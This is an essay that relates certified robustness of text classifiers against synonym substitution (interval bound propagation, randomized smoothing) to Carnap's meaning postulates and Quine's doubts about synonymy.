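# Carnapian Explication and Stipulated Meaning Postulates as Answers to Indeterminate Synonymy

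## Why a guarantee about text needs a definition of equivalence

Robustness certification, a branch of machine learning research, aims to prove that a model's output stays the same when its input changes in certain ways. For a program that sorts texts into categories, the changes of most interest are harmless rewordings. A film review, for example, should receive the same verdict whichever of several equivalent phrasings its writer chose. Proving this requires an exact definition of which phrasings are equivalent. Philosophers have doubted, most famously since W. V. O. Quine's attack of 1951, that sameness of meaning is definite enough to supply one. A reply can be built from the work of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), the logical empiricist Quine was writing against. It is to stipulate an equivalence for the task instead of looking for one in the language.

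### The form of the guarantee

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It classified a review containing "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" as negative with 78.0% confidence. A search program then replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and made two smaller changes ("regarded" for "considered", "youngsters" for "kids"). The network classified the new version as positive with 59.8% confidence, though a reader would almost certainly still consider it negative.

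What one wants is a classifier whose verdict survives harmless rewording. Nobody can prove that a classifier has this property, or that it lacks it, until somebody defines "harmless rewording". Let *x* be the review, and let *f* be the classifier, so that *f*(*x*) is its verdict. Let *B*(*x*) be the perturbation set: the set of altered texts, fixed by a written rule, over which the guarantee is to hold. The guarantee then has this form:

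for every *x′* in *B*(*x*), *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*).

A certificate is a proof that this holds for a given review, or a statistical guarantee of it with a stated confidence.

What the formula guarantees depends on how *B* is defined. If *B*(*x*) contains only *x*, every classifier satisfies the formula. If *B*(*x*) contains all possible texts, only a classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies it. A useful definition lies between these extremes, but the formula doesn't specify which one to choose. When the set is too small, the guarantee is true but covers very little. Enlarging it too far requires the classifier to ignore differences that should affect its output.

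The formula also doesn't require the verdict to be right, so a classifier can satisfy it by making the same mistake about a review and all its variants. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, therefore add that *f*(*x*) must equal the true label. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that have a certificate and are classified correctly. On film reviews, Ye and colleagues reached 87.35% with BERT, a widely used language model. Without their method, BERT classified 91% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after an attack program reworded them.

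### Why testing is not enough

Trying out rewordings is not a practical substitute for the formula, because there are too many to check. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word of a review a short list of permitted substitutes and let all the words vary at once. The median film review then had 10^31 variants, and the review with the most had 10^271. A machine that checked a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

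Random sampling cannot rule out every failure, and a hostile writer needs only one. If a tester draws 10,000 variants at random and the verdict holds on all of them, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 variants in 10,000 fail. For the median review, that still allows about 3 × 10^27 failures.

A program that searches for failures finds them more reliably than random sampling, but it can still miss some. Jia and colleagues trained one network on the original reviews plus randomly reworded copies, a common remedy. It classified 35.2% of test reviews correctly when attacked by such a program, but their proof method could certify only 0.3%. The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Another network, trained using the proof method, scored 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, which narrowed the uncertainty to less than a percentage point. However, its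 accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for an ordinary network.

Some certificates rest on samples. Ye and colleagues certify a modified classifier that takes a vote over random rewordings of its input, and they estimate the vote by sampling. They then use a theorem to derive a bound from that estimate that covers every member of the perturbation set. The statistical error, which they suggest setting at 1%, is the risk of issuing a certificate wrongly, not the share of variants exempt from the guarantee.

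### Images have a distance, text does not

Certification came to text from image recognition, where the choice of *B* looks easier. An image is a grid of numbers, so one can measure the distance between two images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used distances: the number of pixels that differ, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the largest change to any single value. With the last, *B*(*x*) is the set of all images in which no value differs from the original by more than a bound *ε*. A typical bound is 8/255, which lets each value change by up to eight steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

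If the bound on such a set is small enough, a viewer cannot tell its images apart, and images that nobody can tell apart presumably show the same thing. We can therefore accept the set as harmless without a theory of what images depict.

Pixel distance is still a rough measure. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible but produces a large distance, while removing a few important edges can change what a person sees and produce only a small one. The behavioural study in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that the whole family of pixel distances fits human perception badly, as do several more elaborate measures. The image set therefore leaves out many harmless changes and may let in some harmful ones. But anyone can compute pixel distance, and it is hard to dispute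 for images close to the original.

Text has no region of imperceptible changes around the original, because a reader can see every change. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which changing "film" to "films" switched the classification of a dismissive review from negative to positive. A one-letter change is as small as a change to a text can be, but it is still visible. It is harmless because the review still means the same thing, or nearly so. Image researchers could avoid the notion of equivalent meaning, but a guarantee about text needs it from the start.

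The number of changes made to a text does not show whether its meaning has been preserved. Morris and colleagues change the meaning of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day by replacing one word, "summer's", with "winter's". They also garble the line until "summer's" reads "5umm3r's". Many characters then differ from the original, but a reader can still make the line out. Similarly, inserting "not" into a review that says "I would recommend this film to anyone" reverses its meaning, while "Everybody should see it" makes much the same recommendation as the original without sharing a word with it.

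Researchers can assign words numerical positions based on which words appear near them in large bodies of text, then measure the distances between those positions. Closeness reflects shared topic as much as shared meaning. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2024) rejects it as a proxy for similarity of meaning because it admits substitutes that merely belong to the same subject and may change whether a sentence is true. Alzantot and colleagues, and later Jia and colleagues, used positions that other researchers had adjusted to push opposites apart. Even with this adjustment, a series of small steps can connect words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as one, along with neighbours of neighbours, they found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary would fall into a single class, including "good",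 "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

If a classifier had a certificate at every text, its verdict would have to stay constant along every chain of permitted swaps. On those neighbour lists alone, some chain leads from "a good film" to "a bad film", so a useful classifier can have certificates only at some texts. "Equivalence" is also, strictly, too strong a word for what these lists lay down, because an equivalence relation must be transitive and being a near neighbour is not.

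Researchers use many different sets of variants. *CluCERT* (2025) replaces randomly chosen words with "semantically similar" ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) deals with stray special characters in a prompt and with a fixed collection of 200 prompt formats. Researchers have no common standard for what such a set should preserve. Jia and colleagues say their substitutions preserve the correct label, whereas Ye and colleagues, whose synonym lists come from much the same source, say theirs preserve the meaning. The choice matters in practice. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, reports evidence that a significant portion of the variants produced by existing techniques do not keep their label, and *NLP Verification* (2024) warns that verification loses much of its practical value if the set contains many invalid sentences.

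### The doubt about synonymy

The obvious remedy is to let *B*(*x*) contain exactly the texts that mean the same as *x*, but this relies on synonymy, which is sameness of meaning between words, phrases or sentences as people ordinarily use them. The pair "cheap" and "inexpensive" illustrates the problem with relying on it.

Merriam-Webster gives "inexpensive" for one sense of "cheap", along with other senses such as "of low quality" and stingy. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" does no harm in "the tickets were cheap", but it turns "the special effects look cheap" from a complaint into something closer to praise for thrift. Whether the two words are interchangeable therefore depends on context, which a list of word pairs doesn't include. Alzantot and colleagues filter out substitutes that sound wrong in their surroundings, but such a filter could miss this change in meaning because "the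 special effects look inexpensive" sounds natural.

Even when the context fixes the sense as low price, people still say that a hotel was inexpensive but not cheap. Perhaps the two words share a meaning and differ in tone, or perhaps a hint of poor quality is part of what "cheap" means. Both accounts fit everything that speakers say, which is what philosophers mean when they say that usage underdetermines meaning. Such cases are common. Edmonds and Hirst (2002), in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice*, hold that absolute synonymy is "quite rare", if it exists at all, and that most so-called synonyms differ in implication, style or attitude. A speaker may call the same person skinny, thin or slim, depending on whether they want to disparage, stay neutral or compliment. This is a problem for a sentiment classifier, which is supposed to detect attitude.

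A criterion for when two expressions share a meaning would settle such cases, but there is no generally agreed criterion. One natural candidate defines synonymy in terms of analyticity. A sentence is analytic if it is true by virtue of meaning alone, as philosophers have said of "no bachelor is married". "Cheap" and "inexpensive" would then be synonyms if "all and only cheap things are inexpensive" is analytic. But a familiar definition of analyticity relies on synonymy, which makes the two definitions circular. *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* sets out this definition, which Quine considers. It counts a sentence as analytic if replacing words with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, such as "no unmarried man is married". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, difficulties of this kind led Quine and others to doubt whether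 there is any fact of the matter about meaning and translation in general.

Many linguists and philosophers do not share the doubt about synonymy, and work with formal notions of it that they find clear enough for their purposes. The question remains open, but an engineer who wants a certificate this year cannot wait for it to be settled.

### Stipulating an equivalence

An engineer may not have to settle whether two texts mean the same in order to give a guarantee. The formula for the guarantee refers to a classifier, a text and a set, but not to meaning. Ye and colleagues write that they expect every variant to mean the same to human readers, but their theorem does not depend on this. It would hold for any synonym table that met its formal conditions.

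Carnap similarly held that the builder of a language decides, for a purpose, what counts as analytic in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carnap vs. Quine on the Analytic-Synthetic Distinction* compares this with how mathematicians choose definitions. One textbook defines a continuous function by one condition and proves a second condition equivalent to it, another does the reverse, and neither is mistaken. Even Quine accepted the synonymy that an explicit definition creates. The builder of a certificate could likewise write down which rewordings count as equivalent for the task, publish the rule, and prove the guarantee relative to it. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* already does something similar by adopting the criterion that two expressions are equivalent if and only if each entails the other.

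No published work seems to interpret robustness certificates in Carnap's terms. The closest uses of his ideas concern feasible computation, in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), and explainability, in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024). Applying his ideas to certificates is therefore a new argument that has to be judged on its own merits. It is also subject to a warning in the explainability paper that no strict proof can show that a formal concept captures an intuitive one, because the intuitive concept has no formal statement.

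Suppose the builder of a film-review classifier puts "cheap" and "inexpensive" on the published list of swaps, and the proof succeeds. The builder can then truthfully say that no swap on the list will change the verdict on this review. That may be the most an honest guarantee about text can offer. But a user who remembers the special effects example will ask why this pair is on the list, and it is hard to see how the builder could answer without saying that the two words mean the same, at least in the respects that matter. This leads to what may be called the relocation objection, that stipulation only moves the indeterminacy of synonymy into the choice of what to stipulate. Whether Carnap's reply can meet this objection depends first on what someone does when they stipulate an equivalence.

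## How meaning postulates lay down equivalence by decision

Carnap (1952), in *Meaning postulates*, starts from two sentences that a person can know to be true without checking any facts: "Fido is black or Fido is not black" and "If Jack is a bachelor, then he is not married". To know that the first is true, a person only has to understand "or", "is" and "not", because it would still be true with any other name and adjective. The second also depends on what "bachelor" and "married" mean, and it may be false if "tall" replaces "married".

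Ordinary logic covers only the Fido sentence. Carnap wanted to replace the loose idea of truth by virtue of meaning with an exact concept that covers both sentences, and he called this kind of replacement an explication. He knew that Quine doubted anyone could supply such a concept, but he did not share the doubt. He was offering it for constructed languages, and doing the same for natural languages seemed to him to raise problems "of an entirely different nature".

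### The language before any postulate

The language in Carnap's paper has names for individuals (a, b and so on), variables, the usual logical words and a few predicates, which are signs for properties. The predicates B, M, R and Bl are meant to stand for Bachelor, Married, Raven and Black. Carnap gives truth tables for the logical words but no rule for what the predicates apply to, so nothing yet connects B with unmarried men or with M.

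Carnap uses state-descriptions to define what is true by logic alone in such a language. An atomic statement applies a predicate to a name, as Bb does. A state-description is a conjunction that contains, for every atomic statement, either that statement or its negation, and nothing else. Each one describes a way things might be, as completely as the language allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* reports that Carnap thought of them as something like Leibniz's possible worlds.

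A statement is L-true ("L" for "logical") if it holds in every state-description. Three more terms follow from this one:

- A statement is L-false if its negation is L-true.
- *S* L-implies *T* if "if *S* then *T*" is L-true.
- *S* and *T* are L-equivalent if "*S* if and only if *T*" is L-true.

With one individual, b, and the predicates B and M, there are two atomic statements and therefore four state-descriptions:

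| State-description | "Bb or not Bb" | "If Bb then not Mb" |
|---|---|---|
| Bb and Mb | true | false |
| Bb and not Mb | true | true |
| not Bb and Mb | true | true |
| not Bb and not Mb | true | true |

"Bb or not Bb" holds in all four rows, so it is L-true. "If Bb then not Mb" fails in the top row, where b is a married bachelor. That row is logically possible because nobody has yet laid down that B and M are incompatible.

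### What a postulate adds

Carnap lays it down with a meaning postulate, which he labels P1:

for all *x*, if B*x* then not M*x*.

P1 is false in the top row and true in the other three. Let P be the conjunction of all the postulates that the builder of the language has adopted. Carnap's definition is then:

*S* is L-true with respect to P if and only if P L-implies *S*.

This means *S* must hold in every state-description in which P holds. "If Bb then not Mb" holds in all three remaining rows, so it now counts as analytic. The builder can get the same result by setting up a second language that contains only the permitted state-descriptions and calling a statement analytic when it holds in all of them. In that language "Bb and Mb" is L-false.

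With a single individual, P1 amounts to the sentence it was supposed to support, so the example looks circular. Adding another individual, c, shows what the postulate contributes. There are now four atomic statements and 16 state-descriptions, and P1 leaves nine of them, since each individual can be a bachelor, married or neither. P1 alone makes "if Bb then not Mb" and "if Bc then not Mc" analytic, along with compound statements such as "if everyone is a bachelor, nobody is married".

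P1 doesn't define "bachelor". It would hold equally well if B stood for Cat and M for Dog, and exchanging the two letters gives an equivalent postulate. Carnap holds that analyticity needs no more than this. If the intended meanings stand in a logical relation, here incompatibility, the builder must include a postulate for it but can leave out the rest of the meaning.

To make two words equivalent, the builder needs a postulate with "if and only if". Carnap notes that an explicit definition, written as a statement in the language itself, is a special kind of meaning postulate. Let F stand for "film" and V for "movie", and adopt:

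for all *x*, F*x* if and only if V*x*.

With one individual, a, there are again four state-descriptions: a is both F and V, only F, only V, or neither. The postulate rules out the two mixed cases. In the remaining two, Fa and Va have the same truth value, so they are L-equivalent with respect to the postulate. The truth value of a compound statement in this language depends only on which individuals each predicate applies to, so replacing F with V anywhere in one produces an equivalent statement.

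Meaning postulates are harder to apply to English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) discusses "woodchuck" and "groundhog", two names for one species. Somebody who has never connected the names can believe that Phil is a groundhog without believing, in any ordinary sense, that he is a woodchuck. Another difficulty is deciding which English words the letters stand for. In "a film of grease", "film" is not an instance of F, and "a movie of grease" is nonsense. A builder who wants to apply the postulate to real sentences therefore needs a further rule for recognising when "film" means F. The word "cheap" raised the same difficulty for lists of word pairs.

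"If and only if" also commits the builder to more than a list of permitted swaps does, because equivalence is transitive and so extends to pairs the builder never considered. If the neighbour lists of Jia and colleagues were written as postulates of this form, they would make "good" equivalent to "bad".

### A matter of decision

Carnap says that whether bachelors can be married, and therefore whether P1 belongs in the system, is "not a matter of knowledge but of decision" for the builder. "Bachelor" is a poor test of this claim because everybody would decide the same way. Carnap's raven example is a better one.

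Suppose the builder wants R and Bl to correspond to "raven" and "black". The meaning of "black" is fairly clear, but that of "raven" is vague in everyday speech, and usage may not settle whether a raven must be black. Carnap sees no point in an elaborate study of the question, whether by introspection or by statistics on how people talk. The builder has to choose whether R is to entail Bl. If so, the system gets a postulate P2:

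for all *x*, if R*x* then Bl*x*.

Suppose a white chick hatches in a raven's nest. In a language with P2, which makes being black part of the meaning of R, the chick is not an R, however much it resembles its parents, and the builder will want another word for it. In a language without P2, it can be an R that happens to be white. The builder might be astonished if he had believed that every R is black, but the meaning of R did not exclude a white one. People using the two languages can agree about everything they observe in the nest.

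Carnap has a strong case when the predicates really are new signs. Until the builder adopts some rules, R has no meaning for anyone to discover or get wrong. If a survey found that 70% of English speakers say ravens must be black, that would be a fact about the word "raven", and the builder could still choose either way for R. Two builders who choose differently do not contradict each other, because they have specified different languages. Carnap concludes that it is not the logician's job to prescribe postulates to people who construct systems. Builders choose postulates according to how they intend to use the signs, not what they believe about ravens.

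Builders usually do have English in mind, though, and Carnap allows for this. If a builder wants the system to mirror some of the meaning relations between English words, knowledge of English may influence the decision. The builder can still fail to achieve this. Someone who set out to model ordinary English and adopted the postulate that all bachelors are married would have an acceptable formal language but a very bad model of English. English usage can't make the postulate false within the system, but it can give the builder a reason to change it.

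A decision about words can also contain a claim about the world. Carnap noticed this with words for dispositions, which philosophers had tried to introduce through tests. Suppose we introduce "magnetic" with two rules. If someone holds an object near iron filings and they cling to it, the object is magnetic. If someone passes an object through a coil of wire and no current flows, it is not magnetic. Each rule looks like a harmless stipulation, but together they imply that no object ever attracts the filings and then fails to produce a current, which an experiment could refute. Carnap therefore replaces such a pair with a weaker postulate, that both rules hold if no object ever gives conflicting results. This postulate has no factual consequences for the tests.

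The same check applies to the raven example. If the builder has already ruled that R applies to every chick of two ravens, P2 implies that all such chicks are black, and one white chick would refute P2. The builder can decide only what earlier rules have left open.

### Relations and degrees of confirmation

Postulates also served a technical purpose. Let Wab mean that a is warmer than b. Some state-descriptions will then include Wab, Wbc and the negation of Wac, although if a is warmer than b and b is warmer than c, a must be warmer than c. Others will include Waa, which means that a is warmer than itself. John Kemeny and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had independently noticed that such state-descriptions do not represent possible cases.

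Dependent properties such as Bachelor and Married are less troublesome, because the builder can replace them with independent ones that express just as much. Carnap says this won't work for relations like Warmer. One way out is to avoid basic relations altogether, or at least the customary kinds. The other, which Kemeny proposed, is to keep them and add postulates. Two are enough for Carnap's example:

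- For all *x*, *y* and *z*, if W*xy* and W*yz* then W*xz* (transitivity).
- For all *x*, not W*xx* (irreflexivity).

Asymmetry now follows without a postulate of its own. If Wab and Wba both held, transitivity would give Waa, which irreflexivity forbids. So if a is warmer than b, b is not warmer than a.

With three individuals there are nine atomic statements of the form W*xy*, and therefore 512 state-descriptions. Carnap's two postulates leave only 19. In six of these, one object is warmer than another while a third is neither warmer nor cooler than either. This is impossible if W compares exact temperatures, since the third object would have to be exactly as warm as both. But if W means "feels warmer to the hand", the six cases are possible, because the third object may be too close in temperature to each of the others for anyone to feel a difference. A builder who means exact temperature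 should add another postulate to exclude the six, and one who is modelling touch should not. The English word "warmer" doesn't settle which is meant, so here too the builder has to decide.

Carnap openly admits that the method has the disadvantage of needing a new basic concept, "meaning postulate". The builder of a system must either define this concept separately for each system, by listing the postulates, or leave it undefined. Quine had already attacked semantical rules of this sort. In return, the builder gets more freedom in choosing which predicates to start with.

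Carnap also worked out what postulates do to inductive logic, his theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The theory gives each state-description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight of a statement, *m*, is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it holds. The degree to which evidence *e* confirms hypothesis *h* is then

*c*(*h*, *e*) = *m*(*e* and *h*) / *m*(*e*).

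When the builder adopts P, every state-description that violates P gets a weight of zero, and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. Carnap proves that the new degree of confirmation, *c′*, satisfies

*c′*(*h*, *e*) = *c*(*h*, P and *e*).

Adopting a postulate thus changes degrees of confirmation in the same way as adding it to the evidence. If each of the four film-and-movie cases has a weight of 1/4, then without the postulate, learning that a is a film confirms that it is a movie to degree 1/2. With the postulate, the degree is 1, and no further evidence consistent with the postulate can lower it. This increase comes entirely from the builder's decision, not from any new observation, and a person who rejects the postulate can go back to 1/2.

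### When postulates describe a language people already speak

The logician Richard Montague, Carnap's colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied formal semantics of this kind to English. In *Universal Grammar*, Montague (1970) declared that there was "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. If so, postulates should work for English as well.

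Montague used models where Carnap had used state-descriptions. A model contains individuals, possible worlds and times, and assigns each word a meaning built from them. Without postulates, a model can give most words any meaning of the right grammatical type, so in some models things can walk without moving. Postulates exclude such models, much as P1 excludes married bachelors. Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2014) use this example in *Models in Formal Semantics and Pragmatics*, where something is a model of English only if everything that walks in it also moves.

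The best-known cases come from Montague's *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973). "John finds a unicorn" implies that a unicorn exists, but "John seeks a unicorn" can be true even if none exists. Montague first treated both verbs as relations between a person and something more abstract than an individual. One postulate then narrows "find" to an ordinary relation between individuals. Another makes "seek" equivalent to "try to find".

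Partee (2016), in *Lexical Semantics in Formal Semantics*, calls such postulates "modest partial definitions". They aren't meant to be complete, and they generally connect words to other words rather than to things in the world. She thinks almost any clause in an ordinary dictionary entry could become one. A linguist can use them to state that "employer" and "employee" are converses, or that if Ann is Bill's cousin then Bill is Ann's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many linguists now write the properties of a single word directly into its meaning and keep postulates mainly for relations between words and for the structure of models, such as the order of time.

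These postulates look like Carnap's, but a linguist who proposes one is making a claim about English that can be false. A lawyer might object that a claimant seeks damages without trying to find any. The linguist would then have to limit the postulate to one sense of "seek" or give it up, whereas nobody could bring such an objection against P2. English can also change. Partee observes that "Mary and I are wives" may now be ambiguous. A postulate that every wife has a husband would once have described usage well but no longer would, whatever anyone had decided. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, Carnap (1955) himself classed the analysis of meaning in existing languages as empirical investigation.

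Linguists have also argued about how much postulates can achieve even when they are correct. Partee credits Thomas Ede Zimmermann's *Meaning postulates and the model-theoretic approach to natural language semantics* (1999) with showing the danger of using them to get around certain problems in how the meanings of sentences depend on their parts. In *Semantic Values and Model-Theoretic 'Semantics'* (2014), Zimmermann objects more broadly that a theory of this kind never specifies what any expression means. He argues that exactly the same models fit English and a language just like it except that "cat" and "mouse" have swapped meanings, so the theory cannot distinguish the two languages.

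More postulates would not obviously help. *On PTQ*, a survey of Montague's 1973 paper, describes models with only one individual, in which "Some man is not Bill" is false at every time and in every possible world. A linguist can exclude these with a special postulate, but there seems to be no systematic way to exclude every such model without assuming the intended one from the start. Kaufmann and Kaufmann call singling out the intended model by postulates "hopeless". They also report the reply that postulates already achieve a lot by capturing relations between words, and that the rest may not be a matter of linguistics at all.

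Zimmermann's complaint does little to weaken a certificate, because the builder of a film-review classifier only has to say that "film" and "movie" are interchangeable, not what a film is. But a postulate that makes "good" equivalent to "bad" has the same form, and the formal system gives no reason to prefer either postulate. The builder's reason for adopting only the first has to come from outside the system, most obviously from English.

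That leaves the builder partly in Carnap's position and partly in Montague's. The builder chooses the list of swaps, so no survey of usage can refute a proof that the verdict stays the same under every swap on it. But the people who wrote the reviews were already using English before the list existed. When Ye and colleagues expect their variants to mean the same to human readers, they are making a prediction about those people, which could fail just as "seek" fails for the claimant.

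## How certification methods lay down perturbation sets

In most published work on certification, a researcher chooses a measure of how close two words are and sets a few parameters, and a program then computes the substitutes for every word in a vocabulary, rather than the researcher listing swaps by hand. Jia and colleagues set this pattern in 2019 when they turned the word lists from the attack of Alzantot and colleagues into a set defined precisely enough to prove results about.

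### From word vectors to a set of texts

The procedure starts from word vectors, the numerical positions that researchers assign to words. Jia and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,000 words, with the adjusted vectors that keep opposites apart. Their program builds the set for a given review in four steps:

1. For each word in the review, it finds the eight nearest words.
2. It drops any neighbour that lies beyond a fixed distance. Without this cut-off, a word in an empty region would receive eight substitutes that were merely the least distant.
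3. It tests each remaining substitute with a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is. The test covers the word and the six words on either side of it. A substitute stays if it lowers the logarithm of the probability by no more than 5. With natural logarithms, this lets in a word that makes the passage almost 150 times less probable.
4. It combines the survivors in every possible way.

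Let *S*(*x*, *i*) contain the *i*-th word of review *x* together with its surviving substitutes. Then *B*(*x*) is the set of all texts whose *i*-th word comes from *S*(*x*, *i*), for every *i*. If three words have eight substitutes each and the rest have none, there are nine choices at each of the three positions, counting the original word, so *B*(*x*) contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 texts. With 33 such positions, it contains more than 10^31 texts, the size of the set for the median film review.

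The attack program of Alzantot and colleagues changes one word at a time, then looks up neighbours and language-model scores for the current text. One replacement can therefore affect which others are allowed, and the program can replace the same word repeatedly, so its meaning can drift. Jia and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to define which texts the attacker can reach. They draw up every list of substitutes from the original review and allow one replacement per position, so the set is fixed before any proof begins.

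They also made two smaller changes. A faster language model let them look at six words on either side, instead of one as in the earlier attack. And they applied the language-model filter only when testing a classifier, and trained it against all the neighbours of each word, to keep it from adapting to the quirks of one language model.

Because the lists are fixed in advance, the program tests each substitute with every other word left as the reviewer wrote it, so a combination of substitutes can enter the set without any test of how the words fit together. The filter also lets through some odd single substitutions. In the variants that Jia and colleagues print, "the worst writing" becomes "the toughest writing", and "till" becomes "unless" in a sentence about a viewer who can't wait till a film comes out on DVD.

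The lists also leave some words without substitutes, and a classifier that relied on those words would be easy to certify without being any more robust. Jia and colleagues prevent this for words outside the vocabulary by deleting them from the film reviews. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary, nearly half of it, also have no substitutes because they have no neighbours within the cut-off, and the program leaves them in.

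### Proof by interval bounds

A set of 729 texts is small enough to check one by one, but a simple classifier shows how to avoid doing so. Suppose the classifier gives each word a score, adds up the scores, and returns a positive verdict when the total is above zero. In a three-word review, the nine words allowed at each position have scores in these ranges:

| Position | Lowest score | Highest score |
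|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The lowest possible total is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is above zero, so all 729 texts receive a positive verdict. The proof requires only the 27 word scores, not the score of any complete text. If the lowest score at the first position were 0 instead of 0.6, the lowest total would be −0.1 and the proof would correctly fail, because the text made of the three lowest-scoring words would receive a negative verdict.

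Neural networks don't simply add up word scores, but Jia and colleagues apply the same idea through a technique called interval bound propagation. Each word enters the network as a vector of several hundred numbers. For each of these numbers, the program records the lowest and highest value among the words allowed at that position. Together these ranges form a box that contains all the allowed words. The program then works out, layer by layer, what range each number inside the network can take:

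- For a weighted sum, it finds the lowest result by combining positive weights with the low ends of the ranges and negative weights with the high ends.
- For a function that only rises, it applies the function to both ends.
- For a product of two numbers, it multiplies the ends in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results.

The last layer gives a range for the final score, and if the whole range falls on one side of the threshold, the review has a certificate.

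The ranges are often wider than necessary, partly because a box contains many points that don't correspond to any word. The method also ignores connections between numbers. For example, if one part of the network computes *z*, another computes −*z*, and a third adds the two, the sum is always 0. But if *z* lies between 0.6 and 1.0, the method gives the sum a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Errors like this grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a deep network that is actually robust.

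Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to have narrow ranges. They penalised both the ordinary error and the worst-case error that the ranges allowed, and they enlarged the boxes from very small to full size during training. They also added a layer that rearranges the word vectors before the program draws the boxes, so that the allowed words fit more tightly inside. Without this layer, they couldn't train a network to exceed 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

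All their networks were small by current standards. On film reviews, a convolutional network (CNN), which examines a few neighbouring words at a time, had the highest certified accuracy, at 74.2%. A network that averages the word vectors reached 68.9%. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the words in order and carries information forward, reached 63.0%, perhaps because errors accumulate over more steps.

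They also tested a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the second sentence could change. The best certified accuracy was 72.7% on 9,824 pairs, and accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 83% to 79%. Once a network was trained, the certification program checked 1,000 film reviews in five seconds, while the attack program took more than three hours on the same reviews.

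### Proof by random rewording

Interval bounds require access to a network's internals and become too loose on large models. SAFER, a method by Ye and colleagues, only needs to run the classifier and see its predictions. It certifies a vote over random rewordings of the review, an approach called randomized smoothing.

SAFER uses two lists for each word. The synonym list defines the perturbation set, which is the set of words an attacker may substitute. It contains every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector, or an angle of at most about 37 degrees. A longer noise list supplies the random rewordings. To build it, the program follows chains of synonyms outward from the word and keeps the 100 closest words it reaches, or all of them if there are fewer.

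The proof depends on how much the noise lists overlap. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the program draws its random rewordings from the synonym's noise list instead. If the two lists share 98 of their 100 words, most of the votes still come from the same pool. For example, a review might have three words whose noise lists overlap with those of their synonyms by at least 98%, 97% and 99%. Multiplying these gives about 94%, so no combination of swaps can change any verdict's share of the vote by more than 6 percentage points. If the vote was 90% positive and 10% negative, it stays at least 84% positive, and the review has a certificate.

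The overlaps must be almost complete in long texts. If a review has 100 open positions with 99% overlap at each, the product is only 37%. An attacker could then shift the vote by 63 percentage points, so even a unanimous vote could not be certified. The chains of synonyms help because all the words in a chain of fewer than 100 words have the same noise list, so swapping one for another does not change the vote.

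A longer noise list makes the vote more stable but the rewordings less faithful. Ye and colleagues measured this with a CNN on film reviews. With 20 words per list, it classified 88.5% of unaltered reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, they fell to 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the random versions no longer resembled the review.

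On Amazon product reviews, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds in the same comparison. Such figures also depend on the set-up. Ye and colleagues report 79.74% for the interval method on film reviews, while Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2%. The two papers use different rules for what counts as a synonym, so their percentages measure different things.

SAFER gives every word on a noise list the same chance of selection. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, call this unrealistic because some synonyms are closer than others. They use a staircase-shaped distribution, in which a substitute's probability falls in steps as its distance from the original word grows. With suitable vectors, "movie" would then replace "film" more often than "cinema" would. The grading affects how often the program tries each word in the vote, but a swap is still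 either inside or outside the region the certificate covers.

Zhang and colleagues extend certificates to reordering, inserting and deleting words, using a different type of random noise for each. They tested an LSTM and BERT on news articles, Amazon reviews and film reviews, and report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, applies the voting method to large language models. Its program hides a random selection of words and fills the gaps with similar words from the dictionary database WordNet and from word vectors. It then groups the resulting texts by similarity and counts only the votes from the largest group. The stated guarantee covers any change to up to a given number of words, whether or not the new words are synonyms, even though the program uses synonyms to make the random versions. The proof builds on a result for image classifiers in which a changed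 pixel makes no difference once the program has hidden it. A synonym that replaces a hidden word still depends on what that word was, so applying the image result to synonyms requires a separate argument.

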